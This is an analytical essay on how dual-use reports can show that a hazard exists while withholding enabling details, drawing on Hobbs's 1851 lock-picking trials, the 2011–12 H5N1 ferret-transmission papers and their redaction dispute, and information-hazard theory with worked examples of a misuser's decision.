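# Separating Evidence of a Hazard from the Hazardous Details in Dual-Use Reports

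## What a dual-use report has to show and what it must not teach

A dual-use report describes a finding that could help both defenders and people who want to do harm. Biologists write such reports about pathogens, engineers about flaws in software and machines, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies about dangerous abilities of their own models. The author has to convince readers that a danger exists without teaching anyone how to cause it.

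Suppose an employee of an AI company finds that a model can give real help with a biological weapon, and wants an outsider, perhaps a regulator, to believe this and act on it. The company can easily deny a bare assertion, which also gives the regulator little evidence to work with. The most convincing evidence may be the dangerous answer itself, printed with the prompt that produced it, but a person planning an attack would want the same material. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses the same problem for whistleblowers, linking clear reporting channels both to accountability and to the need to keep others from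 misusing what an employee discloses.

### Dual-use research of concern and information hazards

Much of biology is dual use in a loose sense, since somebody could turn it to harm. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, picked out a smaller group of projects for closer scrutiny and called it *dual-use research of concern* (DURC). The board's definition dates from 2007 and appears again in the NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012). It covers life sciences research that can reasonably be expected to produce knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misuse to endanger public health, agriculture, animals, the environment or materiel. The word "directly" excludes research that might help a weapons programme only at some remove, as almost any result in microbiology might.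 The US government's 2024 wording, which *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) quotes, is more exact and requires that the results be open to misuse "with no, or only minor, modification". The NSABB nonetheless held that most DURC should go ahead, that researchers can communicate it responsibly, and that only a very small part needs special handling in publication.

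In July 2026, the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the DURC policies of 2012, 2014 and 2024. The regulated category is now *dangerous gain-of-function research* instead, which is roughly research that makes a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat. Federal agencies are not allowed to fund it. The policy deals mainly with whether research happens at all. Institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security, and journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, but authors, institutions and editors still largely decide what to print and what to leave out.

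The other term, *information hazard*, comes from philosophy. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes falsehoods, so a fabricated recipe that does not work is not an information hazard, even if it causes alarm. Bostrom also set aside the question of how such harms compare with the benefits of information, so calling something an information hazard is not in itself an argument for keeping it secret. The US policy of 2026 also uses the term, and includes information hazards among the serious consequences that can bring research within its scope.

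In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) applied Bostrom's definition to biosecurity, where they saw concern shifting from dangerous materials to dangerous information. They found the official categories too narrow. US policy at the time covered seven kinds of experiment on a list of agents, and they thought it easy to imagine other work that would produce hazardous information. DURC is a category of biological research projects, while "information hazard" describes what a text reveals, so the term applies equally well to details of a flaw in a bank's software or a capability of an AI model. It is also more useful to an author with a draft, because a project can produce a paper in which only one page is hazardous.

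### The parts of a report

A dispute over locks in Victorian London shows how evidence of a hazard can be separated from the hazardous details. Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith, came to the Great Exhibition of 1851 and told a group of scientific men there that the best English locks were easy to pick. He then opened a Chubb lock in front of them within a few minutes. *National Insecurity* (Kastner, 2006) recounts that critics who had not been in the room doubted the story. On 21 July, Hobbs wrote to Chubb and invited the firm to watch him try another of its locks the next day, on the door of a vault in Westminster. Nobody from Chubb came, but eleven other men did, and they signed a certificate of what they had seen. Hobbs and Dodd reprinted it in 1853 in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*.

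The certificate contains an *existence claim*, which is a statement that a dangerous thing is possible or that someone has done it, without the method. Here the claim is that a man without the key had opened a Chubb lock. The witnesses also recorded the size of the effect. Hobbs needed 25 minutes to open the lock and 7 to lock it again, and he damaged neither lock nor door. They described the conditions as well. The lock had six tumblers and threw three bolts, it was fitted to an iron door built to protect valuable papers, and Hobbs had been allowed to examine only the keyhole. As evidence, the certificate gives the names and addresses of eleven people, including a former Secretary to the Board of Trade, and an assurance from the man who had permitted the trial that Hobbs never had access to the keys. This evidence was good but not perfect, because one of the eleven, the engineer Paul Hodge,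 had already argued in public that Chubb's locks could be picked.

The certificate lacks *enabling detail*, meaning information that makes the dangerous result easier to reproduce, such as a method, a genetic sequence or a prompt. The witnesses mentioned "his instruments" but did not describe them. A writer quoted by Gizmodo also declined, "for obvious reasons", to describe the tools from Hobbs's waistcoat.

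A report needs details beyond the existence claim, as Hobbs's next trial shows. The firm of Bramah had long displayed a padlock in its shop window, with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to open it. Hobbs opened that lock too, and three arbitrators awarded him the money, but he had taken 51 hours, spread over sixteen days, in a room to himself. Bramah paid under protest, objecting that nobody had watched Hobbs work and that he had used fixed equipment which a thief could not have attached to an iron door without discovery. The existence claim is the same in both reports, that Hobbs picked a famous English lock. A banker who also knows the times and conditions can see that the Chubb lock might fail in a single night and that the Bramah lock probably would not.

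The parts sometimes overlap. Reporting that Hobbs had seen only the keyhole reassures sceptics that he had no hidden advantage, but it also informs thieves that seeing the keyhole is enough. Reports on AI models have the same overlap. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which safeguards were active during a test, describe how the testers drew out the model's best performance, and print an example question with the model's response. Outsiders need these details to judge the result well, but McCaslin and colleagues accept that some of them could help people misuse the system.

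### Two readers and two tests

A dual-use report must give a responder enough information to believe the finding and act on it, without leaving a misuser better equipped to cause harm.

A few of the people who must respond to a hazard may need enabling detail that most of them have no use for. A bank that relies on a Chubb lock has to decide whether to keep relying on it, and the certificate is enough for that. The lockmaker has to repair the design. Chubb eventually announced that future locks would include improvements against the methods Hobbs had used. According to Hobbs and Dodd, the firm changed the mechanism after the method became known, in a way that blocked that method, although they thought a skilled operator could still get past it. The firm probably could not have made such a specific repair from the certificate alone.

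Lewis and colleagues point out that misusers also differ in money, time, equipment and practical skill, so the same information can be dangerous in the hands of a hostile state and harmless in those of a lone terrorist who could never use it. Many harmful projects also need several pieces of information. A single piece matters less when many others are still missing, and the hardest piece to discover matters most. That piece may be a knack for a technique rather than a result, and scientific papers seldom convey such knacks.

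Two tests follow from these two readers, and an author can apply both to each part of a report. The belief test is whether removing the part would weaken belief in the hazard or the response to it. The misuse test is whether keeping the part would shorten a misuser's work. The results for the Chubb certificate, with the picking method added for comparison, are roughly as follows.

| Part of the report | Does removing it weaken belief or response? | Does keeping it shorten a misuser's work? |
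|---|---|---|
| Existence claim | Yes: no finding remains | Slightly: a thief learns that the lock is worth trying |
| Size of the effect | Yes: owners cannot judge how urgent the problem is | Slightly: a thief learns how long the job takes |
| Conditions | Yes: critics can blame a borrowed key or a poor specimen | Somewhat: a thief learns that the keyhole gives enough access |
| Enabling details | Hardly for owners, a good deal for the maker | Yes, unless thieves know the method already |
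| Evidence that the authors are right | Yes: the doubts of the first demonstration return | No: a list of witnesses opens no doors |

The oldest argument for publishing everything is that thieves already know the method. "Rogues are very keen in their profession", wrote Hobbs and Dodd, who expected only honest people to suffer from silence and printed the method in full. Their argument assumes that misusers know more than the public, which is true in some fields and false in others. According to Lewis and colleagues, if the likely misusers are few and highly skilled, they probably know an easily discovered fact already or will soon find it, so sharing it mostly benefits defenders. But if they are numerous and unskilled, many may never find even an easily discovered fact on their own, and publishing it gives them what they lacked.

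The misuse test therefore compares a report with what people can already find. In the case of the locks, they could find more than the certificate suggests. Hodge had read a paper on lock-picking to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers on 30 June 1851, three weeks before the trial in Westminster, and Hobbs and Dodd believed that this was where the method first became public. Leaving the method out of the certificate kept it from newspaper readers, but not from those who had attended the meeting. Even so, prior publication does not rule out harm. A report can draw attention to something already in print, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard, or merely reveal that something is possible, which he calls an idea hazard. A sequence that few laboratories could use today may also become more dangerous as equipment gets cheaper, and Lewis and colleagues advise authors to judge the hazard they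 foresee as well as the present one.

The two tests often agree. Witnesses' names pass both and belong in the report. A description of tools that no owner needs to act on fails both, and an editor can cut it with little loss. The hard cases are details that a responder needs and a misuser wants, and the AI employee's transcript is a clear example. Neither test is enough to settle such a case, since somebody must weigh how much more believable the transcript makes the report against how much work it saves an attacker. The NSABB, which split 12 to 6 over one of two papers on the H5N1 bird-flu virus, conceded that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments".

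### Content, timing and distribution

A publisher has more options than printing such material or suppressing it. The NSABB noted that the content, timing and distribution of a communication can each vary.

Changing the content usually means taking something out. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, from a research centre at RAND, gives the example of a hypothetical study of intermediate risk and recommends publishing its results without the methodology or the sensitive data. The NSABB suggested that authors might also add context, such as an account of the safety and security measures around the research.

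Controlling the timing of publication usually means delaying it. The NSABB thought it might be right to hold a finding back until countermeasures exist, have proved effective and are widely available. Delay helps when someone can remove the danger, but does little when no remedy is expected. Chubb had one day's notice of the trial in Westminster, too little time to change any locks. By the time Hobbs and Dodd published the method in a cheap handbook two years later, the firm had changed its design, though locks already on people's doors were presumably as weak as before.

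An author can publish one version of a report and send a fuller one to the people who must repair the fault. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that aims to share details of its tests with government authorities if a model reaches a dangerous capability and poses a serious, unmitigated risk, but finds no commitment from that developer to publish evaluation reports. Sharing details with more people makes claims easier to check but also makes leaks more likely. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) observes that showing outside evaluators a company's internal tests and results helps them verify its safety claims but increases security risk.

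In very rare cases, the NSABB also allowed for not communicating findings at all. It had in mind findings that people with little skill could soon use to cause severe harm to large populations, with readily available materials, little further information, and no adequate countermeasure to stop them.

Several methods let an author show a danger while withholding some of the details. *Redaction* means publishing a document without chosen parts. *Controlled access* gives the withheld material only to people whose identity and purpose someone has checked, for instance in a *sealed annex*, a separate part of the report that goes only to authorised readers. In *outside confirmation*, an independent body examines the details and publicly vouches for the result, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend when a developer has to omit something sensitive. A *stand-in task* is harmless but needs the same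 skills as a dangerous one, so a tester can publish the whole test. A *zero-knowledge proof*, a method from cryptography, convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

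## The H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012 and the advice to withhold their methods

The best-known attempt to redact life-sciences research concerned two papers on H5N1, a strain of bird flu. The virus seldom infects people and does not pass easily between them, but 340 of the 577 people with laboratory-confirmed infections by January 2012 had died. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes a dispute over that death rate. The virologist Peter Palese thought it was too high because the count covers severe hospital cases and misses people who never felt ill. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher on the NSABB, and a co-author replied that the evidence supported fatality rates of 30 to 80 per cent.

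Nobody knew whether H5N1 could evolve to spread among people as ordinary flu does. In 2006 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) named this question a research priority, and the NIH then funded several projects on it. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led another at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the panel paid close attention to laboratory safety, but the virologist Robert Webster, a member, recalled that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface".

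### From the Malta talk to the advice of December 2011

In September 2011, Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his group had produced an H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use to model transmission in humans. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the experiment "stupid", its outcome "very bad news" and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Kawaoka had reached the same general conclusion in a different experiment, using a hybrid virus that was less able to cause disease. Fouchier submitted his manuscript to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

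The claim that the hazard existed was therefore public, in its most alarming form, before the NSABB saw either paper. According to *H5N1* (2014) by Ehrlich, a retired judge who sat on the board, White House national security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services, which asked the board for advice. On 12 October, couriers began delivering copies to eight members, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The rest of the board soon joined, and over five and a half weeks its members exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. They settled their advice on 21 November, and the government announced it on 20 December.

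The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the announcement. The board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and any other details that would let someone with harmful intentions repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to say more about the expected public health benefits and their laboratory precautions. The board had never asked for such cuts before. In 2005 it reviewed two papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus and favoured publishing them in full. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, points out that the board had no legal power over the journals.

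Members of the board explained their reasoning in *Adaptations of avian flu virus are a cause for concern* (2012), a commentary printed in both *Science* and *Nature*. They valued the main finding because scientists had been unsure whether H5N1 could ever become able to spread between mammals, and governments could now prepare for a natural virus that did. But they also thought the possible harm was unusually large, and asked whether someone could use the work to start a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918. They believed that publishing the basic result without the methods would bring the most benefit for the least risk. This is true only if most of the risk comes from knowing the details and most of the benefit comes from knowing the result. The later argument was largely about whether the result alone provides most of the benefit.

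The board's members started with different views. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist, first thought redaction was a slippery slope, but changed his mind when the evidence persuaded him that the experiments were too easy to repeat. Paul Keim, the acting chair, conceded in CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) that the details would get out eventually, as those of nuclear weapons had. He called the advice a request to postpone publication, and hoped that work on vaccines and drugs would get a head start. On this view, the value of redaction depends on how people use the delay.

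From the beginning, the journals would accept redaction only together with controlled access to the full details. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his journal's response would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written plan for supplying the missing information to all responsible scientists who asked for it to protect public health. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, also thought it essential that researchers have the full details. The government said it was working on a way to provide access but had nothing to offer yet. Fouchier's group had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper and had sent *Science* a new version about a week before the announcement.

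### The research pause and the Geneva meeting

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, to allow time for an international discussion. US agencies joined the pause, and the two journals held the papers back. The researchers did not lift the pause for a year.

Some of the resistance to redaction came from the countries where H5N1 was circulating. Flu surveillance relies on governments sending virus samples to laboratories abroad, and both research groups had obtained their samples through a network of the World Health Organization (WHO). In 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, the WHO's member states had adopted a framework under which countries share their viruses and receive some of the resulting benefits. The WHO warned that December that the new research must not undermine this framework.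 Scientific American reported that redaction sounded like withholding to officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had threatened poultry farmers with ruin.

The WHO invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February, where they read both papers under strict security, in full and in redacted form. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, given how urgently public-health laboratories needed the information. No system existed for deciding who should receive the withheld parts, and the participants could not see how to build one quickly, send the data safely to laboratories in many countries and keep it confidential afterwards. Some added that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what was missing, since the research methods were not new.

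This last argument is weaker than it seems, because if a competent flu laboratory could fill the gaps, surveillance laboratories could have filled them too, and redaction would have hindered them little. The argument applies better to the methods than to the results, since a specialist can guess at a familiar technique but would probably have had to repeat some of the work to learn which changes in the virus it had produced. It also matters that most of those at the meeting were academic flu researchers, and that the WHO had asked them to find practical solutions and leave the wider debate for later. Even so, they wanted publication to wait for a plan to explain the studies to the public and a review of the safety and security questions the work had raised.

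### The reversal of March 2012

The NIH then asked the NSABB to review the papers again. On 29 and 30 March the board read revised manuscripts, questioned both authors and heard from flu specialists and security officials. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. In November all the members had wanted both papers restricted, but several things had changed since then, not all of them scientific.

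One was the lethality of the modified virus. News reports in December had described the new strains as both lethal and easily transmissible in ferrets. One of the authors now explained that the virus, although it spread through the air, had killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' noses or windpipes, and that the same was true of the unmodified virus. The majority concluded that the changes did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air, and that the paper would not enable misuse in the near term. They still required that Fouchier not add any information that would let someone build a virus with both properties. In a letter after the meeting, Osterholm wrote that Fouchier had told the board about a further result of this kind.

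The board had also seen new, unpublished evidence about how H5N1 was spreading and evolving in nature. This persuaded the majority that knowing specific mutations might help laboratories judge the danger of strains in birds, pigs and people, and help governments choose strains for vaccines and decide how much vaccine to stockpile. The majority admitted that these uses needed more research. They also worried that other countries would see the United States as hiding useful data and would cooperate less in preparing for a pandemic.

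A third influence was a classified briefing about H5N1 research that national security officials gave the board. Nobody without clearance can know how much it affected the members, or whether it made them more or less worried. In its short public statement after the meeting, the NSABB (2012) attributed the change to new information about misuse and surveillance, and did not mention the briefing.

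Finally, the option the board had chosen in November was no longer available. Members asked about the controlled-access system and learned that the government had not yet found one. Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, told them that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws ruled out a quick solution. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* explains that a 1985 presidential directive left fundamental research either open or classified, and that classification was impractical for work already done in unclassified laboratories. The journals could still have cut the papers voluntarily, but they had made controlled access their condition for doing so. The members understood that they could vote only to publish in full or not at all.

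The 12 to 6 vote was therefore not a vote against redaction, because members who still preferred redaction had to choose between two outcomes they liked less. Keim and several others said afterwards that publication with controlled access to certain data would have been better. Once redaction was no longer an option, no member voted to suppress the paper about a plainly less dangerous virus, but a third voted to suppress the one about a virus whose danger was still in dispute. So the question of lethality probably divided the board, while the lack of controlled access prevented a compromise.

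### The case against publication

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's revised paper was immediately and directly enabling. They read it as showing that the modified viruses spread between ferrets and appeared as pathogenic as the original strain. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University who voted against publication, said he had seen no new data that weakened the evidence on either point.

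The minority also doubted the benefits. Viruses in nature might not evolve as they do in a laboratory, so attention to these mutations could distract surveillance teams from more important ones. The surveillance system of 2012 was also poorly equipped to detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread. The minority accepted that the data might be useful one day, but thought the full benefits were unlikely to come soon.

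This objection is about timing, and the majority did not really answer it. If misuse could begin as soon as the paper appeared, while surveillance needed years to use it, a delay would have done little to set back surveillance and might have prevented some harm. The majority replied that near-term misuse was unlikely, which brings the argument back to the dispute over how lethal the virus was.

Some complaints concerned procedure. Relman said he had too little time to assess new data that no peer reviewer had checked. Osterholm called the presentations one-sided and designed to favour publication. Amy Patterson, who directed the board for the NIH, disagreed. The NIH had paid for the research, ran the board and funded many of the scientists on it. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favoured publishing both papers, admitted that the thought of offending his funder had crossed his mind, but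 said he had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute concerned, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". Ehrlich later proposed replacing the board with an independent presidential commission that would have its own staff and budget and would limit a funding agency's role in discussions of research it had paid for.

### The Dutch export licence

The US government accepted the board's advice in April. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) wrote that the information had clear value for public health and must reach the people who could use it. Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* in early May.

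Fouchier also had to deal with Dutch officials, who held that European export rules applied to his manuscript because others might misuse the virus and the research. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* quotes him refusing to apply for a permit he was convinced he did not need. He eventually applied, and KFF reported that the ministry granted the licence on 27 April, four days after a closed meeting in The Hague. *Science* published the paper in June.

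Erasmus went to court over the principle that publishing such research requires an export permit. According to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013), judges in Haarlem sided with the government, ruling that publication without a permit would have broken European law on the spread of biological weapons. Erasmus appealed. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that the appeal court annulled the judgment in July 2015 for procedural reasons, which left open whether a scientist needs a licence to publish such a paper.

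The Dutch ministry could claim a legal power that the NSABB never had, and it used that power to allow publication of the full paper. Export law also hindered the safer compromise of sharing withheld data only with vetted scientists, because sending the data to a scientist abroad could count as an export too.

### The board's procedure and its four attributes

In November 2012 the NSABB published an overview of how it had reasoned. Reviewers start with the risks. They ask whether a paper contains new information that someone could use to harm public health, whether it exposes a weakness in preparedness, and whether someone could use it against agriculture, the environment or materiel. They estimate how soon the harm could come, and consider how the public might misunderstand or sensationalise the work. They then ask whether this is one of the very rare papers to withhold altogether because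 no benefit could outweigh the risks. If not, they assess the benefits by asking who could use the information and how soon. Finally, they weigh the risks against the benefits and decide on the paper's content, timing and distribution.

The order matters because reviewers never examine the benefits of a paper that fails at the pause. For every other paper, the procedure includes the right questions but no common scale for the answers, and reviewers are told to use their "best professional judgment". They are also not required to check whether the option they choose is practicable. Restricted distribution was on the list, but according to the same document, the real choice was between open publication and severe restriction, such as classification.

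The board also named four attributes of H5N1 research that may call for something other than ordinary publication. The approximate results below come from applying these attributes to the two papers, using the arguments of March 2012.

| Attribute | Kawaoka's paper | Fouchier's paper |
|---|---|---|
| The work creates a strain that spreads more easily or causes worse disease, and could do substantial harm to whole populations | In part: the virus spread between ferrets, but the work used less virulent strains | Disputed: the virus spread between ferrets, but members disagreed about how deadly it was |
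| The harm could come in the near term | No for the majority; less immediate than Fouchier's for the minority | No for the majority, yes for the minority |
| Countermeasures are missing, limited or vulnerable | Yes: the board thought them inadequate for a widespread outbreak | Yes, for the same reason |
| Misuse needs little or no further information, and only accessible skills and materials | Probably not: the techniques were well known, but a deadly strain would have taken further work | Disputed: the techniques were well known, but members disagreed about whether anything important was missing |

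The third attribute applied equally to both papers, so it cannot explain the different votes. The disagreements in the other three rows all depend on how deadly Fouchier's virus was. If it did not combine lethality with airborne spread, anyone trying to misuse the paper still had a research problem to solve, so the harm was further away and the paper alone was not enough to cause it. If it was as deadly as its parent, all three answers change. Ferret experiments could not fully settle how deadly it would be in people, because scientists do not know exactly how results in ferrets carry over to humans. Keim said that even the 12 members who voted for publication were uneasy about this uncertainty.

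Under the board's approach, a study might deserve special handling with only some of the attributes, and a severe enough risk under the first could make the timing or the ease of misuse matter less. This flexibility is sensible, but it means two careful reviewers can agree on every row of the table and still give different advice.

### Whether the details were separable

The redacted papers were never published, so nobody can say whether the gaps would have stopped a misuser or how long the details would have stayed secret. The case did show that most of the system needed to support redaction was missing. The government had no channel for sharing the withheld data and no agreement with the countries whose laboratories needed it. In 2007 the NSABB had recommended that institutions look for risks of misuse at the start of a project and plan how to communicate sensitive results, but its advice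 went largely unheeded. The board received the H5N1 papers only after the experiments were complete and one author had described his results at a conference.

Secrecy also distorted what the public heard about the hazard. For months people knew Fouchier's virus mainly from his dramatic descriptions, while the data that would have qualified them stayed confidential. Ehrlich recalls inaccurate leaks and comments from people who had not read the manuscripts, which board members could not correct without breaking their promise of confidentiality. Some experts with access to the manuscripts also had not understood that the modified viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets. A short public account of the size of the effect, including how the ferrets caught the virus and which of them died, might have corrected this impression without helping anyone make the virus.

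The public claim was enough for some of those who had to respond, but not all. A health minister deciding whether to pay for a larger vaccine stockpile needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, which the announcement of December 2011 had made public. But the announcement did not identify the worrying mutations, which a laboratory that had just sequenced a virus from a dead bird needed to know. The WHO meeting expected such laboratories to use the data for earlier detection, while the NSABB's minority doubted that they could yet do so in time. Both may have been right, since a list of worrying mutations can improve the assessment of a sample without speeding up collection.

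Cutting a few lines from that list would not have made it safe to publish. Lewis and colleagues note that the mutations in Fouchier's virus all existed in natural bird-flu strains, though not all in the same one. Surveillance laboratories could therefore use them as warning signs, because a strain that had acquired several of them might be moving towards transmission between mammals. But a misuser could also learn from the list which mutations to combine, so the mutations were the most valuable information both to share and to withhold. The laboratory methods were easier to separate, and surveillance teams could mostly have done without them, but withholding them would have given limited protection because specialists already knew them.

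An editor cannot solve this problem by changing the text, because the same data have to go to some readers and not to others. Here the rightful readers were in many countries, some of which distrusted the arrangement. Chubb needed to explain a flaw in a lock to one firm's workmen, but a flu warning is useful only if many laboratories have it, and every additional laboratory makes a leak more likely. In this respect, the H5N1 papers were an unusually hard case for redaction. A journal can more easily omit details that only a few people need, as in 2013, when researchers withheld the genetic sequence of a newly reported botulinum toxin.

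The outcome was nonetheless typical. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists disputes over the 1918 flu virus, two strains of bird flu and the synthesis of horsepox virus, and in each case the editors and reviewers ultimately decided in favor of publishing. Once a manuscript exists, its authors and their funder want it published, and the only remaining way to reduce the risk is to withhold part of it.

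The focus of US policy has since shifted from manuscripts to grant proposals. On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the government told its agencies to screen research on 15 dangerous agents and toxins, including H5N1, for seven kinds of worrying result. Epstein traces the rules that followed. In 2013 the health department set conditions for funding experiments like Fouchier's, and one was that researchers were expected to share the results broadly. In 2014 the White House extended the duties of research institutions and, after accidents at federal laboratories, paused funding for some work on flu and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. New guidance in 2017 asked for results to be "responsibly communicated" instead of broadly shared, but the department reviewed only four proposals under its version in seven years. A wider policy followed in 2024, then an executive order that suspended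 funding for the riskiest projects, and in July 2026 the ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. Under the US Government policy, that category also includes changing the species an agent can infect, so both H5N1 projects would probably now be ineligible for federal money. Projects that only might produce such results need an independent review and a plan for reducing the risk, which can include telling journals about the work before submitting a manuscript. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are broad enough to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review bodies.

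## How much is given away by saying that something can be done

When the NSABB first advised printing the results of the H5N1 papers without the methods, it assumed that someone intending misuse gains little from learning that something is possible. If that is false, redaction cannot make a report safe, because also removing the claim that the thing can be done would leave no finding to report. People often abandon hard projects, or never begin them, because they doubt that they will succeed, and a credible report can remove that doubt without describing any of the steps.

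### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form the information takes. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea without a detailed specification. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes merely demonstrating that something is possible makes others more likely to repeat it. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to something people in some sense already know. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm and faces what Bostrom calls a "vast search task" in finding the best one. If defenders talk mostly about viral attacks, they suggest that viruses are more promising than chemicals or explosives.

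Redaction removes data but leaves the idea in place, and it can draw more attention to that idea, since an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues add that a public quarrel over whether to release a result reveals to misusers which approaches experts fear most, and rewards researchers who want notoriety or citations. The months of argument over H5N1 may have spread the idea further than publishing the two papers quietly would have.

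### A misuser's decision

An existence claim matters when it changes whether a misuser makes an attempt, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a misuser values success at 10, puts the chance of success at 0.2, and counts the money, effort and risk of arrest as a loss of 4. The attempt is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, which is less than 4, so the misuser does not try. The decision changes once the believed chance passes 0.4. If a trustworthy source reports that somebody has succeeded, the believed chance moves towards 1, the attempt is worth nearly 10, and the misuser goes ahead.

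How much an existence claim raises a misuser's estimated chance of success depends on what the misuser doubted. The figure of 0.2 combines a belief about whether the thing is possible with a belief about the misuser's own ability. A skilled misuser might think it only 25 per cent likely that the thing is possible, but be 80 per cent sure of managing it if it is. An existence claim establishes that it is possible, so the overall chance rises from 0.2 to 0.8. An unskilled misuser might be 80 per cent sure that the thing is possible but expect only a 25 per cent chance of managing it. The same claim then raises the overall chance from 0.2 to 0.25, and the attempt is still not worth making. Existence claims therefore encourage capable people who doubted that the thing was possible the most.

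For a misuser who has never considered the project, and so has no estimate of its feasibility to revise, a report matters because it presents the project as worth considering. It can do this even if it contains no new facts.

### What the details add

A misuser who knows only that something can be done must still find out how. Suppose there are 20 possible routes, each equally likely to be the one that works, and the misuser tries them one at a time. The search takes between 1 and 20 trials, with an average of 10.5. Naming the working route cuts this to one. In the table, success is still worth 10, but each route tried now subtracts 1 from the misuser's payoff.

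| What the misuser knows | Routes left | Average number of trials | Bits revealed about the route | Average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that one route works | 20 | 10.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A hint that rules out 15 routes | 5 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| The route itself | 1 | 1 | 4.3 | 9 |

A misuser who has only the existence claim knows that success is possible but still does better by not starting, because the search costs more than the prize is worth. Redaction works in this case, but not when trials cost little. If each trial costs 0.2, as it might for somebody testing software automatically, the search costs 2.1 on average, and the existence claim alone is enough to make it worthwhile.

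The bits in the table measure how far a hint shortens the list, with one bit for each halving. Picking one route out of 20 takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, and a hint that leaves five routes provides log₂ (20/5) = 2 of them. That is less than half of the information, but on average the hint saves 7.5 of the 9.5 trials that naming the route would save. An author who thinks of such a hint as less than half of the answer therefore badly underestimates how much it helps.

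In practice, some routes are more likely to work than others. A specialist starts with the most promising few, so withholding a method delays a specialist less than a beginner. This may partly explain why outsiders were able to rediscover the circuits that Google withheld when it published a proof of what the circuits could do.

### How harmless statements add up

Several statements can together reveal a method that none of them reveals alone. Suppose a thief knows that a lock will open if one of four tools is used on one of its five parts, so there are 20 combinations to try. A newspaper describes the tool, which leaves five combinations. A trade journal's report of a repair mentions the part that the maker strengthened, which on its own leaves four. Both editors could reasonably think they had withheld the method, but a thief who reads both publications has it. The newspaper gave away 2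 bits of information and the journal 2.3, which add up to the 4.3 needed to identify one combination out of 20.

The bits can simply be added because the tool reveals nothing about the part. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, observed that only independent information is even approximately additive. A second newspaper describing the same tool would therefore have added nothing. Wiener also thought two items of information have little value until somebody combines them. During the Second World War, an equation he had helped to solve came up in three secret military projects that could not share results. Making the solution available to all three took the equivalent of three separate discoveries, with a delay of between six months and a year, or probably more.

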